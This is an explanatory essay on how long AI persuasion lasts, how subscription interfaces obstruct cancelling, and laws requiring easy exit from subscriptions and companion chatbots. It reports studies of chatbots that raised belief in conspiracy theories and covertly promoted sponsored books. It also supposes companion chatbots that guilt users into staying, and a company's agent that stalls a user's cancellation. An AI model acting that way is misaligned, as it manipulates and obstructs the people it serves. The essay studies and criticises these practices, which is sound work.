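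In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a chatbot talked with 2,190 Americans and argued against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports similar experiments in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). The conversations again lowered belief at the time, but one to two months later only some of the analyses found lower belief in other conspiracy theories.

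AI's effects on political opinions have faded faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults in which AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. They followed up on conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a month later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. They asked 2,782 of the people who had talked with the AI or a human persuader for their opinions again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

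The evidence is thinner for values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants moved towards their own chatbot's way of thinking, and much of the difference between the groups remained two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier answers.

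The table also includes a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid their users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view.

| Study | What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards moral rules | 2 weeks | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards consequences | 2 weeks | 74% |
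| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |

The studies used different measures and arguments, so the rows don't form a single curve, but they suggest that a large part of one conversation's effect disappears within weeks and most of it within a year. Ruth talks to her chatbot every night, which could renew an influence faster than it fades. Velez and colleagues found no clear build-up over eight weeks, but their hidden arguments were brief and rare. A companion that talked about Ruth's sister every evening would be a much stronger treatment.

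Fading also doesn't undo what people did in the meantime. If Ruth turns down the job in March because she distrusts her sister, and the distrust is gone by October, somebody else will have the job. Likewise, a voter whose opinion returns to normal a month after an election can't change their vote.

A lasting effect isn't a sign of manipulation either. The most durable change in these studies came from showing people evidence against conspiracy theories, which most of us would consider helpful. An evaluator who treated lasting effects as suspicious would penalise good arguments because people remember them.

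### Asking again after full disclosure

The exit test can be repaired by asking instead whether the influence would survive if the person learned how it had worked and could then freely reconsider. This turns Christman's thought experiment into a practical procedure. An evaluator tells the person what the influencer did and why, corrects anything false, and lets them choose again without penalty.

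The repaired test handles the hard cases better than resistibility or reversibility does. Ruth would return the sofa if she learned that the salesman had lied. She would still believe that her wrist is broken if she learned everything about the X-ray, and her niece would not want to forget how to read. People who learned that their chatbot had been slanting its answers could at least discount them. Only the contented convert remains difficult, because the recruiters shaped the person who would be reconsidering.

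In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. In the first study, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In a second study, with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

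In a later study in the same paper, with 1,272 people and four newer models, corrections again removed the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory but preserved the effect of arguing against one. This result is even more useful for the repair because, under a good test of influence, the effect of a misleading case should disappear while the effect of a better-founded one remains.

But the corrections came immediately after the conversations, when people could still remember what had persuaded them. Someone who learns the truth a year later may have forgotten the false claims but kept the impression they left. The second chatbot also argued against the theory, so part of the fall to below the starting level may reflect its persuasion and not just the loss of the earlier effect. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same correction to people whom no chatbot had misled.

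In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave people a chance to reconsider a choice. They secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored titles first, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they made that decision again after the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and which titles were sponsored.

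In the groups whose chatbots had pushed sponsored titles, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only 30 to 39 per cent had kept it in the first place, so roughly one keeper in seven changed their mind. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most keepers still kept their book, and infer that the persuasion produced choices people largely stood by. That reading is too generous to the chatbots, mainly because the only alternative was a dollar, while the books cost $7.40 on average. A reader who now wished she had picked a different novel could not get it, and might sensibly keep the one she had. A free chance to reconsider would have let her go back to the catalogue.

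The experiment also suggests that disclosure can make fairly harmless influence look worse. In one group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. People in this group were not significantly more likely to choose sponsored books than people who used the search page, yet the share keeping their book still fell by 3.2 points after the reveal. Some people seem to think less of a choice once they learn that a sponsor was involved at all.

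Disclosing the sponsorship in advance made little difference. In another group, participants saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted title, and 55.5 per cent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the label. Participants could tell from the label that a sponsor existed, but not that the chatbot was praising some books and finding fault with others for the sponsor's benefit.

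Correcting false statements is not enough either. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average. They suggest that it misled people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A full disclosure would have to cover what the system left out and what its makers had told it to achieve.

The repair therefore gives up much of what made the exit test attractive. Ruth can count the cancellation screens herself, but she can't tell on her own whether the remark about her sister was a careless guess or the result of training that rewarded whatever kept her talking. She would need the system's instructions and some account of how the company trained it. Even the company may not know why the chatbot made that remark.

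## Obstruction in interfaces and how it is measured

Premise 3, that observers can measure exit cost, is easiest to defend for obstruction, because anyone with an account can look for the obstacles. Researchers have become good at describing and counting them, but have had more trouble finding out how many people the obstacles stop and whether stopping them did any harm.

### Designs that block leaving

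Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term "dark pattern", uses "roach motel" (after an American cockroach trap) to describe a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2023) audited news subscriptions and found that publishers often create a roach motel by combining several smaller tactics.

Forced steps make customers do something unnecessary before they can finish. For example, The Daily Wire, an American news site, made people who wanted to cancel answer three survey questions and type the word "CONFIRM". Visual interference uses layout and colour to steer people towards the wrong button. When the auditors tried to cancel a Financial Times subscription, a button marked "Confirm change" would have moved them to a yearly plan, and the button that cancelled was at the bottom of the page.

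Confirm-shaming is wording that makes people feel bad about their choice. The German site The Pioneer emailed a departing customer telling her that her decision was a mistake, and a companion chatbot can do something similar when its user says goodbye. Nagging is repeating a request the person has already turned down. The Daily Wire sent an offer to rejoin 19 days after the cancellation, a reminder two days later and a second reminder nine days after that. Emails like these can't obstruct an exit that has already happened, but they may bring the customer back.

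In 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns and identified five attributes that such designs can have. A design is asymmetric if it makes one option harder to choose than another, and restrictive if it limits the options available. It is covert if users can't see how it influences them, and deceptive if it gives them false beliefs. The fifth attribute is hiding information that users need. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) used these attributes to study social media.

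A roach motel is asymmetric by definition, and it is also restrictive if customers can leave only by phone. A countdown timer for a sale that never ends is deceptive, but it doesn't make the shop harder to leave. An evaluator who measured only how hard it is to leave would miss the timer, for the same reason that the exit test doesn't detect the sofa salesman's lie.

### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

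The best-documented obstacle course is the one Amazon used for Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and video. Amazon's staff called it Iliad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, sued the company in June 2023. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) alleges that customers could join Prime in one or two clicks. From 2016 until about April 2023, an American customer who wanted to cancel on a computer had to do the following:

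1. She opened a menu called "Account & Lists" and found "Prime Membership", the eleventh item in its third column.
2. On the membership page, she opened "Manage Membership" and chose the last of three options, "End Membership". This did not end her membership but took her to the first page of Iliad.
3. That page reminded her which Prime services she had used and linked to deals, videos and music. Clicking any of these links took her out of the process. To go on, she had to pick "Continue to Cancel" over "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits".
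4. The next page offered other payment plans and displayed a warning icon beside a note about what she would lose. She then had to choose "Continue to Cancel" again.
5. The last page gave her five options. She could ask for a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, let it run out on the renewal date or end it now. Only the last of these, at the bottom of the page, cancelled immediately.

Cancelling took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone. People who had joined through Amazon's television devices could not cancel on those devices.

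Requiring six clicks to cancel Prime doesn't prove that Amazon kept customers against their will. The FTC itself says that Amazon designed the pages to tell customers which benefits they would lose and how else they could pay. Somebody who had forgotten that Prime includes films might be glad of the reminder. According to Vice, internal documents obtained by Insider showed that Prime cancellations fell by 14 per cent after Iliad began. People may have remembered something they valued, or they may have given up trying to cancel.

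Evidence from the court case helps to distinguish the two. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) cites evidence that many customers who entered Iliad and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. They also hadn't clicked a button to keep their membership, and may just have gone to another page. If the reminder had persuaded them to stay, they should have used Prime in that time. They would apparently have lost almost no benefit by cancelling, so something else kept them subscribed.

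Amazon presented evidence that consumers could find, understand and complete the process, and that other subscription services had similar ones. Both sides' evidence could be right, because when a service has millions of subscribers, many can fail to cancel even if most succeed. Amazon also pointed to four other ways of cancelling, including phone and email. The FTC replied that customers rarely used them, and the judge thought a jury could count this against Amazon, since a method isn't simple if customers don't know about it. He left it to a jury to decide whether Iliad was simple.

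Amazon and the FTC settled eight days later, so no jury decided the matter. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would compensate an estimated 35 million people for unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Amazon neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations, and a spokesman told PBS that the company had always followed the law.

The refund terms include a rough measure of who wanted to leave. The court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) granted automatic refunds of up to $51 to customers who had joined through certain pages and used Prime benefits no more than three times in a year. People who had tried and failed to cancel could file a claim if they had used benefits no more than ten times. Low use is a sensible sign that someone doesn't want a delivery service, and companies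 already have the data. This measure would work badly for Ruth's chatbot, because someone dependent on a companion may use it every night and still want to stop.

### What click counts leave out

Researchers usually define obstruction as making a process harder than it needs to be to discourage people, a definition from the design researcher Colin Gray and colleagues. A click count alone doesn't show how hard the process needed to be, so researchers need something to compare it with.

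Sheil and colleagues compared cancelling a subscription with signing up for one. In January and February 2023 they posed as five customers in different places and bought 67 subscriptions to 34 news sites, then cancelled them all. They managed to cancel 63 online. The table gives the average number of clicks each customer needed on news sites from their own country.

| Customer | Clicks to subscribe | Clicks to cancel | Difference |
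|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| British | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Californian | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Texan | 3.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Leaving took more clicks than joining everywhere, though the differences were smaller than one might expect from complaints about subscriptions. The German customer had the smallest difference, partly because German sites took the most clicks to join. The Dutch customer needed slightly fewer clicks to cancel than the German one. A company could therefore improve its score on this comparison by making it more tedious to subscribe, without making it any easier to cancel.

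The averages also leave out some of the worst obstacles. The Texan customer had to phone The Wall Street Journal to cancel, and that subscription is excluded from the Texan average because a phone call has no clicks. Cancelling The Daily Wire took only four clicks, fewer than most American sites, despite its survey and typed confirmation. Sheil and colleagues acknowledge that finding a cancellation link in confusing menus can be harder than clicking through several obvious pages.

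The Wall Street Journal's Californian customer, who lived under stricter cancellation rules, could cancel online in five clicks, so the Texan's phone call was not technically necessary. The call lasted no more than three minutes, but some people dread phone calls, and people with impaired hearing may be unable to make them. Comparing two versions of one product is a good way to separate obstruction from ordinary effort, because the subscriber gives up the same newspaper in both cases.

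### Watching people try to leave

Unlike auditors, who know what to look for and are determined to finish, ordinary users may give up or think they have left when they haven't. Schaffner, Lingareddy and Chetty (2022), in *Understanding Account Deletion and Relevant Dark Patterns on Social Media*, therefore studied both the interfaces and the people using them. They found that platforms offered inconsistent ways to delete an account and often made the process difficult. According to *About Engaging and Governing Strategies* (2023), the study covered 20 popular social networks and found that users had trouble completing the deletion. The Conversation cites a finding that at least 35.5 per cent of attempts to delete a social media account did not end in a deleted account.

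A failure rate is more useful for the exit test than a click count because it measures how often people who try to leave end up staying, but it doesn't explain why they stay. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have settled for deactivating the account, which usually hides it without erasing anything. To find out, researchers would have to ask them, preferably soon afterwards.

For *Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers recorded the shortest route through six privacy and safety tasks, including deleting an account, on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Eleven teenagers then attempted the tasks on platforms they already used, sharing their screens and describing what they were looking for. Most attempts took more effort than the researchers' route.

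The two differ by the effort it takes to find the way out and check that it worked. An auditor might find that Ruth can delete her account in five clicks, while Ruth herself tries the app's settings, the app store and two help pages before she finds the right menu. But the study is small, and the teenagers used accounts that the researchers had created for them. They could delete these without losing any messages or friends, so the results don't show whether leaving causes distress.

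### How much obstruction changes what people do

To find out how many people an obstacle stops, researchers need to know what the same people would have done without it. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz randomly assigned survey takers to three groups. They offered every group a data-protection plan that was free for six months and then charged a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second met mild dark patterns, such as a button marked as recommended and an extra screen for those who didn't press it. A third met aggressive ones, including several more screens and forced waits.

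The share of people who accepted rose from 11.3 per cent with the plain offer to 25.8 per cent with mild dark patterns and 41.9 per cent with aggressive ones. People were randomly assigned to a version, so the design must account for nearly all of the difference. The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version did not. The mild version also worked better on people with less education. A company can therefore obstruct people effectively without receiving many complaints, and an evaluator should not treat a lack of complaints as a sign that exit is easy.

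The experiment tested refusing a service rather than leaving one. Participants had no attachment to the plan and no past conversations stored in it. Each version also combined several tactics, so the figures don't isolate the effect of obstruction. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately and found that obstruction, hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective. Telling people to act quickly had no clear effect.

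In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment records from 23 million accounts to study real departures from ten subscription services. When a bank replaces a lost or expired card, the next payment may fail unless the customer enters the new number, so doing nothing can end the subscription instead of continuing it. Many more customers than usual leave in those months. A card's replacement date has little to do with how much its owner enjoys the service, so the extra departures suggest that some customers had been paying for something they no longer wanted.

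Einav and colleagues estimate that inattention raises sellers' revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent, depending on the service. Suppose, for example, that a customer wants a service for only ten months, but has a one in five chance of remembering to cancel before each monthly payment after that. She will make four unwanted payments on average, so the seller will earn 40 per cent more from her.

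This measures how much money companies make from customers who stay because of inertia, but it doesn't show how much of the inertia comes from obstruction. A replaced card reminds a customer that she is paying and lets her leave without going through the cancellation screens, and either could explain why she leaves. Some customers who still like the service may also let it lapse because they don't bother to enter the new number, which would make the estimate of inertia too high. Researchers could learn more by checking whether replaced cards cause a bigger jump in departures at services that are harder to cancel. Even then, much of the revenue would probably come from forgetting, which companies can profit from without making cancellation harder.

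### Friction that protects people

Adding up all the effort of leaving would also penalise companies for sensible precautions, such as a single confirmation screen that guards against accidents or a cooling-off period that lets people return if they deleted an account in anger. Maastricht University's *The Instagram zombie accounts* (2023) suggests that some steps in Instagram's deletion process could be "desirable friction", because they give people a chance to reflect. It also points out that Instagram makes deactivating an account much more prominent than deleting it, which is harder to defend.

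Suppose Ruth quarrels with her chatbot and deletes her account. If the company keeps her messages for thirty days in case she wants them back, the delay helps her. It becomes obstruction if the company keeps charging her during those thirty days or has the chatbot write to her every evening. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases by the length of the delay, and so has to look at what happens during it.

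Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, offer a way to distinguish helpful friction from unhelpful friction. They studied people using a chatbot, but the distinction also applies to leaving one. Each of 24 participants wrote short passages without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots deliberately made harder to use. One of the six answered only with questions. Another hid its reply after 15 seconds, and users had to move a slider to see it again.

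All six made the writing slower and more demanding, but the effort went into different things. Participants scored 0.78 out of 1 on recalling what they had written with the questioning chatbot, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot. Some said the questioning chatbot had helped them think. One participant said the timer's only use would be to frustrate people, and another was too busy coping with the disappearing text to develop any ideas. Even so, the timer made people feel that the writing was more their own, and one participant explained that they had simply written it without the chatbot's text.

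Chen and Gero consider friction productive when it directs effort towards the task or the user's own reasoning, and obstructive when it directs effort towards managing the interface. They had already discarded some designs as merely obstructive, including shaking text and long waits. The same friction could help one person and hinder another. One participant who already knew what to argue wanted facts from a chatbot that asked questions, and found more questions annoying. Another chatbot did not answer prompts of fewer than 20 words, and one participant got around this by typing strings of repeated letters.

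For leaving, this suggests that a step is acceptable if it helps the person make or carry out their own decision. Asking Ruth whether she wants a copy of her conversations before the company erases them passes easily. A compulsory survey fails because it makes her think about the company's problems instead of her own. Typing "CONFIRM" might be reasonable before an irreversible deletion, but it gives no protection when someone cancels a news subscription they can restart the next day. Iliad is harder to judge. Its summary of the services a customer had used might have helped her decide, but she had already decided by the time Amazon asked her again two pages later.

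An evaluator can also follow up with people who stop cancelling at a particular step. Suppose 100 people press "cancel" and a new screen stops 20 of them. If 18 of the 20 are using the service happily a month later, the screen probably caught mistakes and second thoughts. If 15 of them have tried to cancel again or have not opened the app since, it mostly obstructed people who wanted to leave. The evidence about Prime members who tried and failed to cancel was a version of this measure. The measure is less reliable for companion chatbots, since a user who gives in to a plea to stay may well go back to talking every night.

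### When an AI agent does the cancelling

AI agents can now operate websites for their users, so click counts may be a poor guide to how hard it is to leave a service. If Ruth asks an agent to cancel her chatbot subscription, going through six pages takes her no more effort than going through one. The agent won't get bored, and she may never see a message saying how much the chatbot will miss her. An agent could also look through her bank statements and ask about subscriptions she hasn't used in months, which would reduce the revenue that Einav and colleagues measured.

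Companies could still make leaving difficult by requiring a phone call or an identity check that Ruth has to complete herself, or by blocking automated visitors altogether. Some of this would be fair, since a stranger's agent might otherwise cancel her account. Misleading labels could also become more harmful. An agent that misread the Financial Times's "Confirm change" button might buy Ruth a yearly subscription and report that it had cancelled her account. She would need proof from the seller, but Sheil and colleagues found that about a tenth of the news sites sent no email confirming a cancellation.

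Delegation can also remove useful friction. A confirmation screen doesn't help Ruth if her agent clicks through it without telling her. The agent would have to ask her itself before deleting anything that can't be restored.

Agents should make auditing obstruction much less work. Sheil and colleagues spent about two months of one person's working time recording and coding their 67 subscriptions, whereas agents could test thousands of services and repeat the test every month. But an agent cancelling in five clicks is little evidence of how long Ruth would have spent looking for the button. A company could also recognise the agent and show it a simpler process than it shows customers.

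Finally, it matters who provides the agent. If the company that makes Ruth's companion also makes her agent, she is asking the company to help her stop paying it. The agent could put off the task or ask whether she is sure, and she might take either for ordinary caution.

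## Legal standards of easy exit, from subscriptions to chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly turned the exit test into a duty. Companies must let people leave easily, whether or not they have manipulated anyone. Some rules define "easily" by comparing leaving with joining, while others judge the exit by itself. A comparison with joining has the same weakness as the click counts for news sites, because a company can satisfy it without making it easier to leave.

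### Leaving as easily as joining

A symmetry rule requires leaving to be at least as easy as joining. The best-known example is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under Article 7(3), people who have consented to a company's use of their personal data may withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If Ruth ticked one box to let her chatbot's maker use her messages for research, she shouldn't have to write a letter to stop it.

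Article 7(3) applies only when a company relies on Ruth's consent, and the company doesn't need her consent if it has another legal ground for using her data, such as needing it to provide the service she signed up for. If she withdraws consent, anything the company lawfully did with her messages beforehand remains lawful, so the article gives her an easy exit but little reversibility.

Officials can check with little effort whether two choices are equally easy to make. In January 2022 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors to their sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The authority relied on French cookie rules rather than Article 7(3) of the GDPR, but the reasoning was similar. It did not have to establish what either company intended, or how many visitors would have refused if refusing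 had been easier.

In October 2024 the FTC applied the same idea to subscriptions with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which required sellers to make cancelling simple and at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. The FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects, according to *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the businesses challenging the rule. The court objected to the procedure, so its decision is not evidence that symmetry is a bad standard.

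The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the court's decision brought back a 1973 rule that does not cover automatic renewals or free trials that turn into paid plans. The new notice imposes no duties and may never lead to a rule. In it, the FTC asks how long cancelling takes by each method, including for the slowest customers, and how much people spend on subscriptions they don't use after trying to cancel them. Data on that spending would be the kind of evidence the court cited in the Amazon case, but for other companies.

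Since June 2026 the EU has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function, usually a clearly labelled button, through which customers can exercise their existing right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. The rule aims to make withdrawing no more burdensome than buying, but it does so by requiring a specific feature that an inspector can look for. The time limit makes it a poor fit for a companion chatbot. Ruth's chatbot began by advising her on recipes and sleep, and the 14 days were long over by the time it advised her about the job in another city.

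### Complying by making sign-up harder

Suppose it takes two steps to subscribe to Ruth's chatbot and six to cancel. A symmetry rule forbids this, but the company could comply either by removing four steps from cancellation or by adding four to sign-up.

The company will prefer whichever response costs it less. In the invented figures below, 100 people subscribe each month at $10 a month.

| Response | New subscribers | Average stay | Revenue from them |
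|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing and break the rule | 100 | 10 months | $10,000 |
| Cut cancellation to two steps | 100 | 8 months | $8,000 |
| Lengthen sign-up to six steps | 90 | 10 months | $9,000 |

This company would lengthen its sign-up unless that drove away more than 20 of the 100 new subscribers, in which case it would shorten cancellation instead. Many companies work hard to make joining quick, so for them the rule might well have the intended effect. But a symmetry rule is weakest against companies whose obstacles to cancelling are most effective. If removing the six steps would halve the average stay to five months, the company could lose almost half of its new subscribers and still earn more by lengthening sign-up.

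Some extra steps at sign-up are useful. A screen that states the monthly price may stop people from subscribing by mistake. But a company that only wants to make sign-up as hard as cancellation could just as well ask new customers to fill in a long questionnaire about their hobbies.

Chatbots make this weakness worse. The FTC's 2024 rule would have barred sellers from making online customers talk to a person or a chatbot to cancel, unless the customers had also done so to sign up. A companion chatbot can sign Ruth up itself by asking her name and what she hopes to talk about. Its maker could then have argued that the exception allowed it to make her talk to the same chatbot, which she had grown fond of, before she cancelled. The rule's requirement that cancellation be simple might have prohibited this, but that requirement is separate from symmetry.

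The comparison also leaves out how a person's position may have changed between joining and leaving. Two clicks to leave in April may be much harder for Ruth than two clicks to join in November, when she was only curious.

### Exits judged on their own

A rule can avoid these problems by setting a standard for the exit alone. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a US statute from 2010, requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. Making sign-up harder doesn't help a company meet this standard. The standard is uncertain, though, because the statute doesn't define "simple" and the Amazon case ended without a ruling on whether a six-click cancellation qualified. The FTC still uses the statute regularly. Gibson Dunn cites a $7.5 million settlement over the alleged concealment of cancellation options.

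The United Kingdom has tried to be more specific in the subscription rules of its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the government has brought forward from spring 2027 to January 2027. According to *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm TLT, companies must make it straightforward to end a contract without unnecessary steps. They must also let people who subscribed online cancel online, and they may not hide the option.

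The government's current position, which it plans to put into official guidance, answers several practical questions:

- A clearly labelled button on a website, in an app or on an account page is acceptable, and so is a web form.
- An email address is unlikely to be enough.
- Telling a bank to stop the payments does not count as an online exit.
- Customers must be able to finish within a short period and without contacting the company more than once.
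- A company may make an offer or ask for feedback, as long as this doesn't prevent a quick and easy cancellation.

The sign-up and cancellation processes need not be identical, so a long sign-up does not justify a long cancellation. Words such as "unnecessary" and "quick" are still open to dispute, and in August 2026 the government had not yet published the guidance.

The UK regime also deals with people who stay because they have forgotten they are paying. Companies must send a reminder at least every six months, or before each payment if payments are less frequent. Customers get another 14 days to cancel when a free trial becomes paid or a contract renews for a year or more. These rules address the inattention that Einav and colleagues found in payment records, which an easy cancellation page can't fix by itself.

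The regime does not cover free subscriptions. If Ruth's niece uses a free companion chatbot, the regime gives her no right to an easy exit, even though she may find the chatbot much harder to leave than Ruth finds a magazine. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about unwanted payments, but it means such a law can do little about influence.

### Chatbots that object to being left

A company could let users cancel their subscriptions in one click and still have its chatbot beg them to stay every time they say goodnight. Subscription law does little to prevent this because a user who says goodnight isn't cancelling anything, but newer rules do cover conversations with chatbots.

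China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require providers to offer a convenient way to exit and to stop the service promptly when a user asks. This is an absolute standard for a single conversation, and an inspector can test it by asking a chatbot to stop. It makes sense for both adults and children. The measures have had wider effects on companion services in China, some of which have closed, but the exit duty is modest because a provider can comply with it and still offer companionship to anyone who wants it.

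American states have targeted chatbots' use of guilt to keep users from leaving. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which has a starting date of 1 January 2027, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. An operator that knows a user is under 18, or that directs its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques". These include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, spend less time with the chatbot or delete their account.

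The clause therefore protects several kinds of exit. Ruth's niece could say goodnight, cut down to weekends or leave for good, and the chatbot should not act hurt in any of these cases. An evaluator could test this by setting up an account for a fictional 14-year-old, saying goodbye in a hundred ways and reading the replies. Deciding what counts as a failure would be harder, because the bill requires reasonable measures but doesn't set an acceptable rate. If a chatbot pleaded twice in a hundred goodbyes, its maker would not necessarily be in breach.

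Other items on Washington's list apply before a user tries to leave. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from prompting minors to return for emotional support, presenting a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship, or producing outputs designed to isolate minors from family and friends. These items aim to prevent dependence, which a rule that covered only goodbyes would not address.

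The bill gives adults much less protection. Ruth's chatbot would have to tell her that it is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, but the bill would not stop it from pleading with her to stay. The bill also excludes ordinary customer-service bots that don't form relationships, so a gym's cancellation bot could probably try to make a teenager feel guilty without falling under these rules.

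Oregon's SB 1546 similarly bans chatbots from simulating distress when a minor tries to leave. New York added a chatbot law, S9051B, in October 2026.

### Two European proposals

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, although more general laws might cover them. The European Commission has since made two proposals, but neither is law, and the Parliament and the member states can still change both.

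The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 would require providers to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Social networks, video platforms and games that include a chatbot could not switch it on automatically and would have to let minors opt out easily. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

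Washington's bill lists things a chatbot must not do, whereas the KIDS Act describes an outcome that providers must avoid. Roeingh shows why lawmakers might want the broader wording. A companion chatbot can remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them, and invite them back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each of these may be harmless alone, but over months they could make the child rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people. A ban on pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye would not prevent this, because the child may never try to leave.

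Article 14 would also stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. Memory makes a companion harder to leave because the user would give up a more useful product and have to start over with another. Limiting memory would make leaving easier, but partly by making the product worse. A child who explained her parents' divorce on Monday might have to explain it again on Tuesday. For a seven-year-old this could be worth it, since a less absorbing chatbot leaves more room for human companions. The limit would be harder to defend for adults, and the proposal doesn't extend it to them.

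The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect consumers of every age. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that every online subscription would need a termination button and that customers would have to be able to cancel in a few clicks. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent*, explains that companies would have to remind customers and get their active acceptance before a free trial became a paid subscription. A customer who did nothing would therefore not be subscribed when the trial ended.

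The proposal would also ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, while the existing ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. An annex lists designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If a court treated a chatbot's replies as part of its interface, a companion that asked Ruth three times to reconsider might break this rule even though she is an adult.

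EU consumer law judges many commercial practices by how they affect a consumer's "transactional decisions". The proposal clarifies that these include continuing to use a service, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A plea that kept Ruth talking for another hour could therefore matter legally even if she paid nothing extra.

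Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives the examples of autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and certain AI interactions. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal, together with the KIDS Act, puts the term "addictive design" into the binding provisions of an EU legislative text for the first time.

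An off switch lets people leave part of a product. If Ruth's chatbot counts how many nights in a row she has talked to it, she could turn off the counter and keep the conversations. Without the switch, she would have to give up the conversations to escape the counter. The switch works only if the unwanted feature can be separated from what she values. A video site still works without autoplay, but what encourages compulsive use of a companion chatbot may be its warmth, its memory and its interest in Ruth's day. Without those it may not be a companion at all, so switching them off could come close to cancelling it.

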